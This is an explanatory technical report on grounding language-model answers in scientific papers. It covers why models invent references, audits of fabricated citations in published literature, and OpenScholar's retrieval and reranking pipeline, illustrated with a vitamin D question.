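# Grounding language model answers in scientific papers with retrieval and reranking

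## Why language models invent sources and how retrieval is meant to prevent it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People use them to look up scientific findings on a question, and the answers often include references. Some of these references are to papers that do not exist, and others are to real papers that do not support the claims they are cited for.

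Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual remedy. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives the model both the passages and the question, so that the model answers from the passages as well as from what it learned in training. Systems built for scientific papers commonly add a second neural network, the reranker, which rescores the retrieved passages. The system then passes only the best few to the model, which must cite them.

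Our running example is the question of whether vitamin D supplements prevent acute respiratory infections, such as colds and flu. Many trials have tested this, and pooled analyses of them have not always agreed, so a model could get the answer wrong in many ways while still citing a source.

### Four faults under one name

Most of these failures are called "hallucination", but the term is too broad. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods, and mention that others use it for any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A lucky guess is a hallucination only under the second definition. For a system that answers from papers, it helps to distinguish four faults, because a different check exposes each one.

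| Fault | What it might look like in an answer about vitamin D | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The answer cites a trial in a real medical journal, and no such trial exists | Looking the paper up |
| Unsupported claim | The answer cites a real trial in older adults for a sentence about children | Reading the cited passage |
| False statement | The answer says that no trial has ever tested daily doses | Comparing the sentence with the evidence as a whole |
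| Extraneous material | The answer explains how vitamin D acts on immune cells, and none of the passages supplied mentions this | Comparing the answer with the passages |

These faults do not always occur together. Extraneous material may be true. A false statement may have a real citation that supports it word for word, if the cited paper is wrong. An unsupported claim may be correct, with its evidence in a different paper. A system can therefore eliminate one fault without reducing the others.

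Fabricated references are the easiest errors to count, because a paper either exists or does not, and most of the large-scale evidence concerns them. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models more often cite real works for claims those works do not make, and these errors are harder to detect.

### How a model writes a reference to a paper that does not exist

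Suppose someone asks a model with no search tool for trials of vitamin D against respiratory infection. References have a fixed format of surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages, and the model fills it in with one probable piece after another. It produces surnames common among people who publish on the topic, then title words that are likely given those surnames and the topic, such as "supplementation" and "randomized", then one of the handful of journals likely to go with that title. No step checks whether the resulting reference exists. This works for a famous paper because its reference appeared many times in the training text, so the most likely continuation at each point is the true one. For an obscure paper, the model has learned the general pattern of a reference but not the specific details.

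Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. All three answers were wrong, though each was plausible for a computer scientist of that generation. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

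Fabricated references show signs of this process. Zhao and colleagues found that the author names in them are 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher's profile. The names that do match belong disproportionately to prominent people, with 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real citations, as one would expect from a procedure that favors likely words. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, also found that fabricated citations list an average of 1.81 authors, fewer than real ones.

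There is a mathematical version of the argument. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements of some type into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They then imagine a test made of equal parts valid statements and random errors, with the model as judge: a statement passes as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong verdicts is the misclassification rate, and it sets a floor under the errors the model makes when it writes:

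error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is tiny when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ is the gap between how much probability the model places on statements above that threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because as long as a gap remains, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the error that training minimizes. With both terms small, a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will also write invalid ones.

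For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's minimum error rate after pretraining is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

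This theory explains invented references less well than it explains wrong birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) opens with non-existent article titles as an example of hallucination. But it also notes that publications tend to appear more than once in training text, and that its argument gives no statistical reason for a model to err on such facts. Rarely cited papers are closer to the birthday case. Errors about other publications have to be explained by the limits of the particular model and by what happens later in training.

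That later stage should teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training on human ratings can discourage abstaining further, because raters tend to rate a confident, well-formed reply above an admission of ignorance.

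Wrong answers of this kind were still common in late 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of stored factual knowledge on more than 40 topics, whose score penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. At its launch that November, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. However, the test covers facts in general, not references.

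Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models asked for references invented them at rates from 19.9% to 91.4%, depending on the model and the date. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation when the prompt did not ask for one, and the paper concludes that fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic". This finding is only partly reassuring, because a model that writes no references has no chance to invent any, and people looking for literature have to ask for them.

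### How many fabricated references reach print

Error rates measured in the laboratory don't account for people who might catch the errors. To see which errors people miss, Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four collections: the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

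Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had misread. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and put those that still had no match into the final pool.

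Many unmatched references have innocent explanations, such as unindexed journals and misspellings, that long predate chatbots. The audit therefore uses the unmatched rate from before language models spread, which stayed fairly stable through late 2022, as a baseline. It counts only the excess above that rate and does not label any single reference as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend from August to December gives an estimate of 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025.

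The projection is an assumption, but there are good reasons to think the total is an underestimate. The four collections hold only part of the scientific literature. The check tests only the title and allows for irregular spelling and formatting, so a real title with invented page numbers passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several other papers cite it, so a fabricated title that has spread from paper to paper could count as genuine.

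The evidence that language models caused the increase in fabricated references is fairly strong but indirect, based on timing and correlation. Across the subfields of arXiv, fabricated references are more common where abstracts show more signs of machine-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Most of the increase comes from papers in which a small fraction of the references are untraceable, as would happen if authors took a model's mixed list of real and invented papers and did not check all of it.

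A separate team, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, published its audit as a research letter in *The Lancet* on May 7, 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the team scanned 2.5 million open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

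Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what the Columbia team found in three years. Much of the difference probably comes from how the audits were designed. Practical Neurology reports that the Columbia team's *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives each paper it lists. An invented paper has no identifier, so the audit could catch one only if the reference carried another paper's number. The team also measured how many of its detections were right, but not how many fabrications it missed. Its count is best read as a minimum based on individual cases, and the larger figure as a statistical estimate of the total. The Columbia team could not determine the cause of the fabrications, and names paper mills (businesses that sell fake manuscripts) and deliberate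 misconduct as possibilities alongside careless use of AI.

The audits agree that the steep rise began in mid-2024, by which time chatbots were starting to search the web. Zhao and colleagues suggest that search tools and automated research assistants may have contributed by making it easy to generate citations in bulk, and they saw no levelling off as retrieval systems improved. Their data cannot show which tool an author used, or whether it searched anything. The figures are evidence that the availability of better tools has not been enough to solve the problem, but they don't show how well a carefully built system performs.

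### The pipeline in outline

OpenScholar is such a system, and this report uses it as the example from here on. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it with colleagues at Meta and several other universities. Asai, He and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. The models, search index and test data are public (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), so outsiders can examine every stage. Ai2 has since built newer research tools based on the same work. OpenScholar's designers report that it invents far fewer citations than a model does unaided, but they warn that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

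OpenScholar processes its collection of 45 million open-access papers before it receives any questions. It splits the papers into blocks of 250 words and attaches the paper's title to each block, which produces more than 230 million passages. A network called a dense retriever then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have similar vectors.

The retriever turns the vitamin D question into a vector too and fetches the 100 passages whose vectors are closest to it. Searches of the web and of Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for papers, add more candidates. Ideally, the candidates include reports of the main trials. They will probably also include passages on vitamin D and bone fractures, or on respiratory infections in people who never took a supplement, because the retriever processes the question and each passage separately and compares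 only their vectors, which are summaries of the text.

The reranker compares passages with the question more closely. OpenScholar's reranker is a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and one passage together and outputs a relevance score. Running it on 230 million passages for every question would take too long, but running it on a few hundred is manageable. The system keeps the ten best passages for questions that draw on several papers and the five best for questions about a single paper.

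These go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer and puts the number of a passage after each statement that needs a source. OpenScholar then has the model criticize its own draft, search again if something is missing, and check the citations. Asai and colleagues write the core of the process as

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

where x is the question, D the collection, R the retrieval steps, G the generator, y the answer and C its citations. The important condition is that every citation in C must correspond to a passage that R returned. A model working from memory has to spell out a reference word by word, with all the chances for invention that this brings. Here it has only to choose a number from a short list, and the bibliographic details come from the collection. It can choose the wrong number, but a valid number always points to something in the collection.

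The components are older than OpenScholar. In 2019 Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho used BERT, Google's language model, to read a query and a passage together and score the match, as cross-encoders still do (*Passage Re-ranking with BERT*). In 2020 Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues trained two BERT networks to encode questions and passages separately, and found that vector search could beat the keyword formulas then in use (*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*). The same year Patrick Lewis and colleagues connected this type of retriever to a text generator and named the combination retrieval-augmented generation (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*). This early work relied mainly on web pages and Wikipedia, whose prose is much easier than that of a clinical trial report.

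### What retrieval should secure, and on what assumptions

One benefit of retrieval is that a model can use papers published after its training ended, because whoever maintains the collection can add them without retraining the model. This helps only if the collection contains the paper that settles the question and the search finds it. OpenScholar's published collection ends in October 2024, and the version behind its main test results ends in January 2023. OpenScholar could find a vitamin D trial from 2025 only through its web search or Semantic Scholar, and if the trial were behind a paywall, it could retrieve the abstract at most.

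Retrieval also lets the model take the size of an effect from the trial report instead of reconstructing it from training. This assumes that the model writes from the passages and abstains when they do not settle the matter. Kalai and colleagues question whether it will abstain, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing decisive.

Finally, retrieval lets a reader who doubts a sentence open the passage behind it, which is impossible when the answer comes from a model's memory. This helps only if the passage supports the sentence and somebody checks. Audits suggest that references often go unchecked. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into their published journal versions, and 85.3% of those references were still there after editors and reviewers had finished. A quick search for the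 title is no longer a safe check either, because a growing number of nonexistent papers have entries in Google Scholar as a result of being cited by other papers.

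## Preparing the papers and retrieving candidate passages

Later stages cannot recover a paper that the collection lacks or the search misses. If a collection holds 80% of the trials of vitamin D against respiratory infection, and the search finds 75% of those, the answer can draw on at most 60% of the trials, however capable the model that writes it. OpenScholar can search again when its draft has a gap, but only in the same sources.

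### What the collection holds

A collection of abstracts is the easiest to prepare. Abstracts are short and clean, contain the main result, and are usually free to read even when the full paper is not. But they leave out most of the detail. In a vitamin D trial, for example, the results for participants who were deficient at the start may appear only in a table in the full text.

Full text is harder to get because many publishers don't allow others to copy it. Asai and colleagues kept license-protected papers out of OpenScholar for this reason. OpenScholar's 45 million papers are split into 234 million passages, an average of 5.2 passages, or about 1,300 words, per paper. A research article usually runs to several thousand words, so many of the papers are probably included only as abstracts. If a full article fills 20 passages and an abstract fills one, about 22% of the papers are included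 in full.

The two live searches fill some of the gaps, but each has its own bias. The first uses Semantic Scholar, which handles long questions badly, so a language model turns the question into keywords, and OpenScholar takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. New trials have few citations, so this search favors older work, including pooled analyses that later trials may have overturned. The second is a web search that adds ten results from academic sites such as PubMed.

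The date of the last update also matters, for both new findings and retractions. Updating the collection doesn't always require retraining the retriever. When Asai and colleagues replaced the older version of their collection with the newer one, the same retriever found many relevant papers from 2023 and 2024.

### Getting the text out

Many papers are available only as PDFs. A PDF records where each character sits on the page but not which sentence or column it belongs to, so software has to reconstruct the reading order and may interleave lines from two columns. Superscript formatting can also be lost, turning 10⁶ into 106. Some files encode the Greek letter µ as an "m" in a symbol font, so 25 µg of vitamin D is extracted as 25 mg, a thousand times the actual dose. A language model that copies the passage will then report the wrong dose and cite the paper as its source.

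Extracting text from a PDF damages tables most. If the column headings are separated from the numbers, it is no longer clear which number belongs to, for example, the placebo group. Equations often turn into stray symbols that no search will match. It is better to avoid PDFs where possible. PubMed Central offers many articles as structured XML, and arXiv has the LaTeX source of most of its papers. Where only a PDF exists, it helps to store each table as its own passage, with the caption attached and the headings repeated in every row. Comparing fifty random passages with the original pages before indexing will reveal most systematic errors.

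### Cutting papers into passages

Retrievers work on passages because one vector for a whole paper loses detail, and because a reader who checks a citation needs to see the lines that support it. There are several ways to split a paper into passages.

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks of words | Simple, and works on badly extracted text | Cuts through sentences and results |
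| Fixed blocks with overlap | Keeps results near a boundary whole | More vectors, and near-duplicates in the results |
| Paragraphs or sections | Follows the author's own units | Lengths vary widely, and errors in extraction spoil the boundaries |
| Single sentences | Matches a narrow question closely | Loses the population, dose and comparison |

OpenScholar's 250-word blocks don't overlap, a design Asai and colleagues took from earlier work. A 60-word statement of a result has a 24% chance of being split between two blocks, because it would cross a boundary from 59 of its 250 possible starting positions. Starting a new 250-word block every 190 words would keep every such statement whole in at least one block, but would produce 32% more blocks.

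A passage from the middle of a results section may contain only "the intervention group had fewer episodes", with no mention of vitamin D. OpenScholar therefore attaches the paper's title to each passage, but the title seldom gives the dose or the participants' ages. Some systems also add the section heading, or have a language model write a sentence explaining the passage's context in the paper. Generating that sentence takes one model call per passage, and any made-up detail in it goes into the index.

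There is also a theoretical reason to keep passages short. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a toy model in which each document is a list of unrelated items and the question names one of them. The chance that a random irrelevant document outscores the right one is roughly exp(−c·d/n), where d is the number of dimensions in the vector, n is the number of items and c is a constant. Doubling the number of items therefore has the same effect as halving the number of dimensions. The formula overstates the problem for scientific text, because connected prose is easier to summarize than a random list, but a passage covering three topics is still harder to represent than a passage covering one.

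### Dense retrieval

A dense retriever scores a passage by the dot product of the question's vector, q, and the passage's vector, p:

s(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

The score is high when the two vectors have large values in the same positions. If all vectors have length 1, as in most current systems, the score equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

OpenScholar stores 234 million vectors, one per passage, each with 768 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, a vector takes up 1,536 bytes, roughly the size of the passage's own text, and the full set takes up about 359 GB.

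The network learns to produce useful vectors by contrastive training. Each training step presents questions with their relevant passages and a number of irrelevant ones, and adjusts the network to lower this loss, known as InfoNCE:

L = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln [ Σ over relevant p of exp(s(qᵢ, p)/τ) ÷ Σ over all p of exp(s(qᵢ, p)/τ) ]

Here M is the number of questions and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in score affect the loss. For example, if a question has one relevant passage scoring 0.8 and two irrelevant ones scoring 0.6 and 0.1, with τ = 0.05, the relevant passage gets 98.2% of the total and the loss is 0.018. If the 0.8 and 0.6 scores were swapped, the relevant passage's share would fall to 1.8% and the loss would rise to 4.02. The passage scoring 0.1 has almost no influence in either case. Training therefore depends on having distractors among the irrelevant passages,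 such as one about vitamin D and bone fractures, because the network learns little from passages it already ranks far down.

Few scientific fields have large sets of questions with known relevant passages. Asai and colleagues avoided the need for them by continuing to train Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, for 500,000 steps on scientific papers, news and mathematical text. Contriever's training method treats two random passages from the same document as a matching pair, so it needs no labels. But two passages from one paper can share a subject without one answering the other, so a retriever trained this way should be better at finding the right topic than at telling which passages on that topic answer the question.

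Comparing a question with every stored vector would take about 180 billion multiplications, so large systems usually run an approximate nearest-neighbor search instead. One common method sorts the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centers are closest to the question. A system that searches 64 of 16,384 clusters examines about 914,000 vectors, or 0.4% of the collection, and misses any relevant passages in the other clusters. Searching more clusters finds more of these passages but takes longer, so developers should compare the system's results with an exact search on a sample of questions.

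### Keyword search with BM25

BM25 needs no neural network. It adds up a score for each word t that the question and the passage share:

score(q, p) = Σ w(t) · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·ℓ/ℓ̄))

w(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

In these formulas, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, ℓ is the passage's length, and ℓ̄ is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The constants k₁ and b are often set near 0.9 and 0.4.

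The weight w(t) is higher for rarer words. If "effect" appears in 20 million of OpenScholar's passages and "cholecalciferol", the chemical name of vitamin D₃, appears in 20,000, their weights are 2.5 and 9.4, so one match on the rare word adds almost four times as much to the score as one match on the common word. The rest of the formula limits how much repetition raises the score. In a passage of average length, ten occurrences of a word add only 1.74 times as much as one. The constant b reduces the advantage of long passages, which contain more words of every kind.

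Exact matching suits scientific names because a small difference in spelling can change the meaning greatly. For example, the enzyme CYP27B1 converts vitamin D to its active form, and CYP24A1 breaks it down. BM25 treats the two names as unrelated words and gives both a high weight because they are rare. A dense retriever splits each name into fragments, some of which the two names share, and then encodes them in a single vector with the rest of the passage. Exact matching also suits chemical formulas, trial registration numbers and abbreviations. Its advantage depends on how the software divides text into words. If it splits at hyphens, "IL-6" becomes "IL" and "6", and the "6" matches thousands of irrelevant passages.

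BM25 can't connect different words for the same thing. A question about colds shares no keyword with a trial that reports "upper respiratory tract infections". BM25 can also match an abbreviation with the wrong meaning, as when "ARI" stands for acute respiratory infection in one paper and aldose reductase inhibitor in another.

### Merging two rankings

Since the two methods tend to miss different passages, many systems run both. The methods score passages on different scales, so adding the scores directly makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each passage's rank. Each passage receives 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and the system sorts by the sum.

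| | Rank in dense list | Rank in BM25 list | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| Passage B | 5 | 6 | 1/65 + 1/66 = 0.0305 |

Passage B wins because both methods rank it highly. The constant of 60 favors such passages because it reduces the score differences between the top ranks. With a constant of 0, passage A would win by 1.025 to 0.367.

Rewarding agreement between the two methods is a disadvantage when only one of them can find the answer. A passage that BM25 ranks first and the dense retriever misses scores 1/61, the same as a passage that both rank 62nd. This matters less if a reranker follows, since the passage only needs to be in the candidate list.

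OpenScholar pools the candidates from its three sources and sorts them with the reranker, without rank fusion. It doesn't run BM25 on its own passages, so exact keywords count mainly in the two live searches. To find a rare gene name in the full text of a stored paper, it relies on the dense retriever alone.

### The limit on single vectors

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a vector of fixed size can't represent every combination of relevant documents. They imagine a collection of n documents in which any set of k documents might be the right answer to some question. For each set there must be a question vector that scores every document in the set at least 2γ above every document outside it. All vectors have length 1. The proof shows that these question vectors need room:

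1. Take two different sets, S and T, with question vectors u and w. Some document i is in S but not T, and some document j is in T but not S.
2. By assumption, u scores i at least 2γ above j, and w scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives (u − w)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the document vectors.
3. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so u and w must lie at least 2γ apart.
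4. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of them fit.

The number of possible sets, C(n, k), can't exceed the number of balls, so

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, and OpenScholar's 234 million passages, the minimum is 75 dimensions for sets of 10, 652 for sets of 100 and 1,248 for sets of 200. OpenScholar's 768 dimensions meet the first two minimums but not the third.

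These numbers depend on how large a gap is required, so they are less decisive than they look. Wang, Yin and colleagues proved in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the gap can't exceed about 1/√k in a large collection, whatever the number of dimensions. For sets of 100, that limit is about 0.1, half the 0.2 used in the calculation above, so no number of dimensions would be enough. If even the smallest gap is acceptable, the number of dimensions needed depends only on k, not on the size of the collection. S and colleagues put it at 2k + 1 at most, so 5 dimensions are enough to retrieve every possible pair.

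A tiny gap is of little use in practice, because rounding the vectors to save space or slightly rewording a passage could reverse the order. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed that the largest possible gap needs a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k). Because of the logarithm, a collection can grow a thousandfold with only a modest increase in vector size. This helps explain why vectors of about 1,000 numbers work as well as they do on very large collections.

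#### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test set, LIMIT, to see whether real retrievers struggle. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has exactly two correct profiles. These all come from a group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly all 1,035 possible pairs.

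Leading single-vector retrievers struggled to reach 20% recall at 100. Even when the collection contained only the 46 relevant profiles, the best of them found fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in their top two results. BM25 came close to a perfect score because the questions repeat the words of the profiles. Replacing the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", lowered BM25's score by more than 89% and that of the dense retriever Qwen3 Embedding by 38.9%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given the questions and all 46 profiles together.

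Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles if a computer adjusts the vectors directly, without any text. The real models had up to 4,096, so their failure doesn't show that the vectors were too small. S and colleagues looked for other possible causes, including overlap between names, because a question about iced tea can bring up people who like black tea. But restricting the test to dissimilar words that aren't split into fragments raised the single-vector model's recall at 10 only from about 1% to 3%, so splitting names explains little of the failure.

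Unfamiliar material explains more of the low recall. Training on similar questions raised recall at 10 to about 40%, but it lowered recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web search questions, by more than 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached a recall at 10 of only 2.8%, using a different model and a training set that shared no items with the test.

In a literature search, the type of question matters more than the proof. Most questions about vitamin D and infection need passages on one subject, whose vectors already lie close together. Trouble is more likely when a question combines conditions that seldom occur together, such as trials in nursing homes that used daily doses and also reported fractures. According to VentureBeat, a warning sign is that the system keeps retrieving one relevant document but misses the others. It reports that Weller and colleagues advise combining dense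 retrieval with other methods. Running a separate search for each condition is another way around the problem.

#### Several vectors per passage

A multi-vector retriever stores one vector for each token (a word or fragment of a word). It matches each token of the question to the most similar token in the passage, then adds up the similarities to score the passage. A rare name thus keeps its own vector. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed families of questions and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank correctly, while multi-vector representations of moderate size are enough. On LIMIT, the multi-vector method in *No More K-means* (2026) reached 98.1% recall at 100.

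Storage is the obstacle to keeping a vector for every token. With 300 tokens per passage and 128 numbers per token, OpenScholar's index would grow from 359 GB to about 18 TB before compression. Compression has narrowed the difference, but most systems that search large collections still retrieve candidates using a single vector per passage, then use a cross-encoder to compare those candidates closely with the query.

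### Results on scientific questions

LIMIT is artificial, so a builder also needs results on real scientific text. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares several retrievers on public test sets. For each question, it counts only as many top results as there are relevant documents, so a question with five relevant papers is scored on the top five results. This is much stricter than recall at 100.

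They also worked out how well each index could perform in principle. For every question, they gave an optimization program the right answers, and it searched for the question vector that would retrieve them. The last column of the table gives the recall of these ideal vectors on the Qwen3 index.

| Test set | Task | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | Ideal question vector |
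|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Find evidence for a scientific claim | 54% | 63% | 55% | 100% |
| NFCorpus | Health and nutrition questions | 17% | 24% | 5% | 99% |
| SciDocs | Find the papers that a given paper cites | 11% | 19% | 9% | 98% |
| TREC-COVID | Questions about COVID-19 | 24% | 48% | 9% | 74% |
| BRIGHT, biology | Questions that need reasoning | 16% | 7% | 8% | 95% |
| BRIGHT, earth science | Questions that need reasoning | 20% | 23% | 17% | 100% |

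Qwen3, a large dense retriever from 2025, leads on five of the six sets. BM25 leads on BRIGHT's biology questions, which is surprising because the relevant documents in BRIGHT often share few keywords with the question. The biology set has only 103 questions and TREC-COVID only 50, so the exact percentages on both are uncertain. The multi-vector model's low scores may be partly due to the setup, which cut off each question after 32 tokens. Its success on LIMIT evidently doesn't extend to every scientific task.

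In all six rows, the ideal vector does far better than any real retriever. The passages are mostly in usable positions, and the hard part is turning the question into the right vector. However, the comparison favors the ideal vector, because a program given the answers can exploit coincidences in the passages' positions that can't be inferred from the question. Wikum and colleagues also proved that for one task, which they concede is contrived, a small network could retrieve perfectly, but any learning algorithm that uses only averages over its training data would need exponentially many steps to find that network.

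Training a retrieval model on your own questions doesn't reliably improve retrieval. After such training, Qwen3 rose from 63% to 77% on SciFact but fell from 24% to 23% on NFCorpus. Across BRIGHT, it averaged 98% on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones. Retrieving more candidates helps more reliably. Recall rose on all the benchmarks as Wikum and colleagues increased the number of results to 100, although the single-vector models still fell short of the ideal.

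Most of these test sets are also much smaller than a working collection. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts, while OpenScholar has about 45,000 times as many passages. When S and colleagues added a million unrelated web passages to SciFact, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector retrieval. With more passages in the index, more of them score highly by chance.

### Measuring recall at 100 on one's own questions

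Public scores therefore say little about how a retriever will do on a particular collection and field. Measuring this directly takes a set of questions, a list of the relevant papers for each, and a simple ratio:

recall at 100 = relevant papers among the first 100 results ÷ all relevant papers

The questions should come from the people who will use the system, in their own words. Questions that a language model writes from the stored passages tend to reuse the passages' wording, which makes every retriever look better than it is, especially BM25.

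The list of relevant papers must not come from the retriever under test, because that retriever's recall would then automatically be 100%. In medicine, systematic reviews are a good source, because their authors search several databases and list every trial they include. Where no review exists, a specialist can judge the combined top results of BM25, a dense retriever and an outside search engine. Papers that all three miss stay off the list, so recall measured this way is still somewhat too high.

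Suppose a review of vitamin D and respiratory infection includes 40 trials. The collection contains 32 of them, and 24 have at least one passage in the top 100. Overall recall is 24/40, or 60%. Separating coverage (32/40, or 80%) from recall within the collection (24/32, or 75%) shows that eight trials need to be added and another eight need a better search. Someone should also check which passages were retrieved for a sample of the papers found, because a passage from the introduction counts as a success here but may contain nothing about the trial's results.

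The test should run on the whole collection, since a small sample leaves out most of the competing passages. Topics with more than 100 relevant papers need a cut-off larger than 100, because the top 100 results can't include them all. TREC-COVID has an average of 494 relevant documents per question, so recall at 100 could reach only about 20% on a typical question.

A test with more questions can detect smaller differences. If recall varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 50 questions give an average accurate to about ±8 points, and 200 questions give about ±4. To compare two retrievers, it is better to run both on the same questions and average the differences, because hard questions tend to lower both scores and so affect the difference less.

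## Scoring the candidates with a transformer reranker

High recall at 100 means only that the useful passages are somewhere among the top 100 candidates. For the vitamin D question, the retriever might rank a large prevention trial 60th, below dozens of passages on related subjects. A reranker can move that trial into the top ten, which are the only passages OpenScholar's generator receives.

### Reading question and passage together

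BERT and today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each layer adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector, in proportions that the network calculates from the vectors. This process, called attention, gives "cold" different vectors in "cold weather" and "caught a cold".

A dense retriever processes the question and the passage separately, so attention works only within each text. A cross-encoder joins the two texts into one sequence, and every word of the question can attend to every word of the passage. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), the sequence holds up to 64 tokens of the question and as much of the passage as fits within 512 tokens overall. A special marker at the start gathers information from both texts, and a final layer turns the marker's vector, h, into a score:

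s(q, p) = σ(w·h(q, p) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The network learns w and b in training. The value in brackets, called the logit, can be any number, and the function σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

Two invented passages show why joint reading helps:

- Treatment passage: "Adults in hospital with an acute respiratory infection received vitamin D or a placebo. The supplement did not shorten the infection."
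- Prevention passage: "Healthy adults took 25 µg of vitamin D or a placebo every day from October to March. Fewer people in the vitamin D group caught an acute respiratory infection."

Only the prevention passage helps to answer whether supplements prevent infections. Suppose a dense retriever produced vectors of just four numbers, with these meanings:

| | Vitamin D | Respiratory infection | Trial procedure | Prevention (+) or treatment (−) | Dot product with question |
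|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Treatment passage | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.98 |
| Prevention passage | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The treatment passage ranks higher. Its vector matches the question's on both large numbers, and being about treatment lowers its score by only 0.02. The prevention passage has more words about dose and schedule, which move its vector away from the question's. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but the problem is similar. The retriever encodes each passage before anyone asks a question, so the detail that matters to a particular question may have little influence on the vector.

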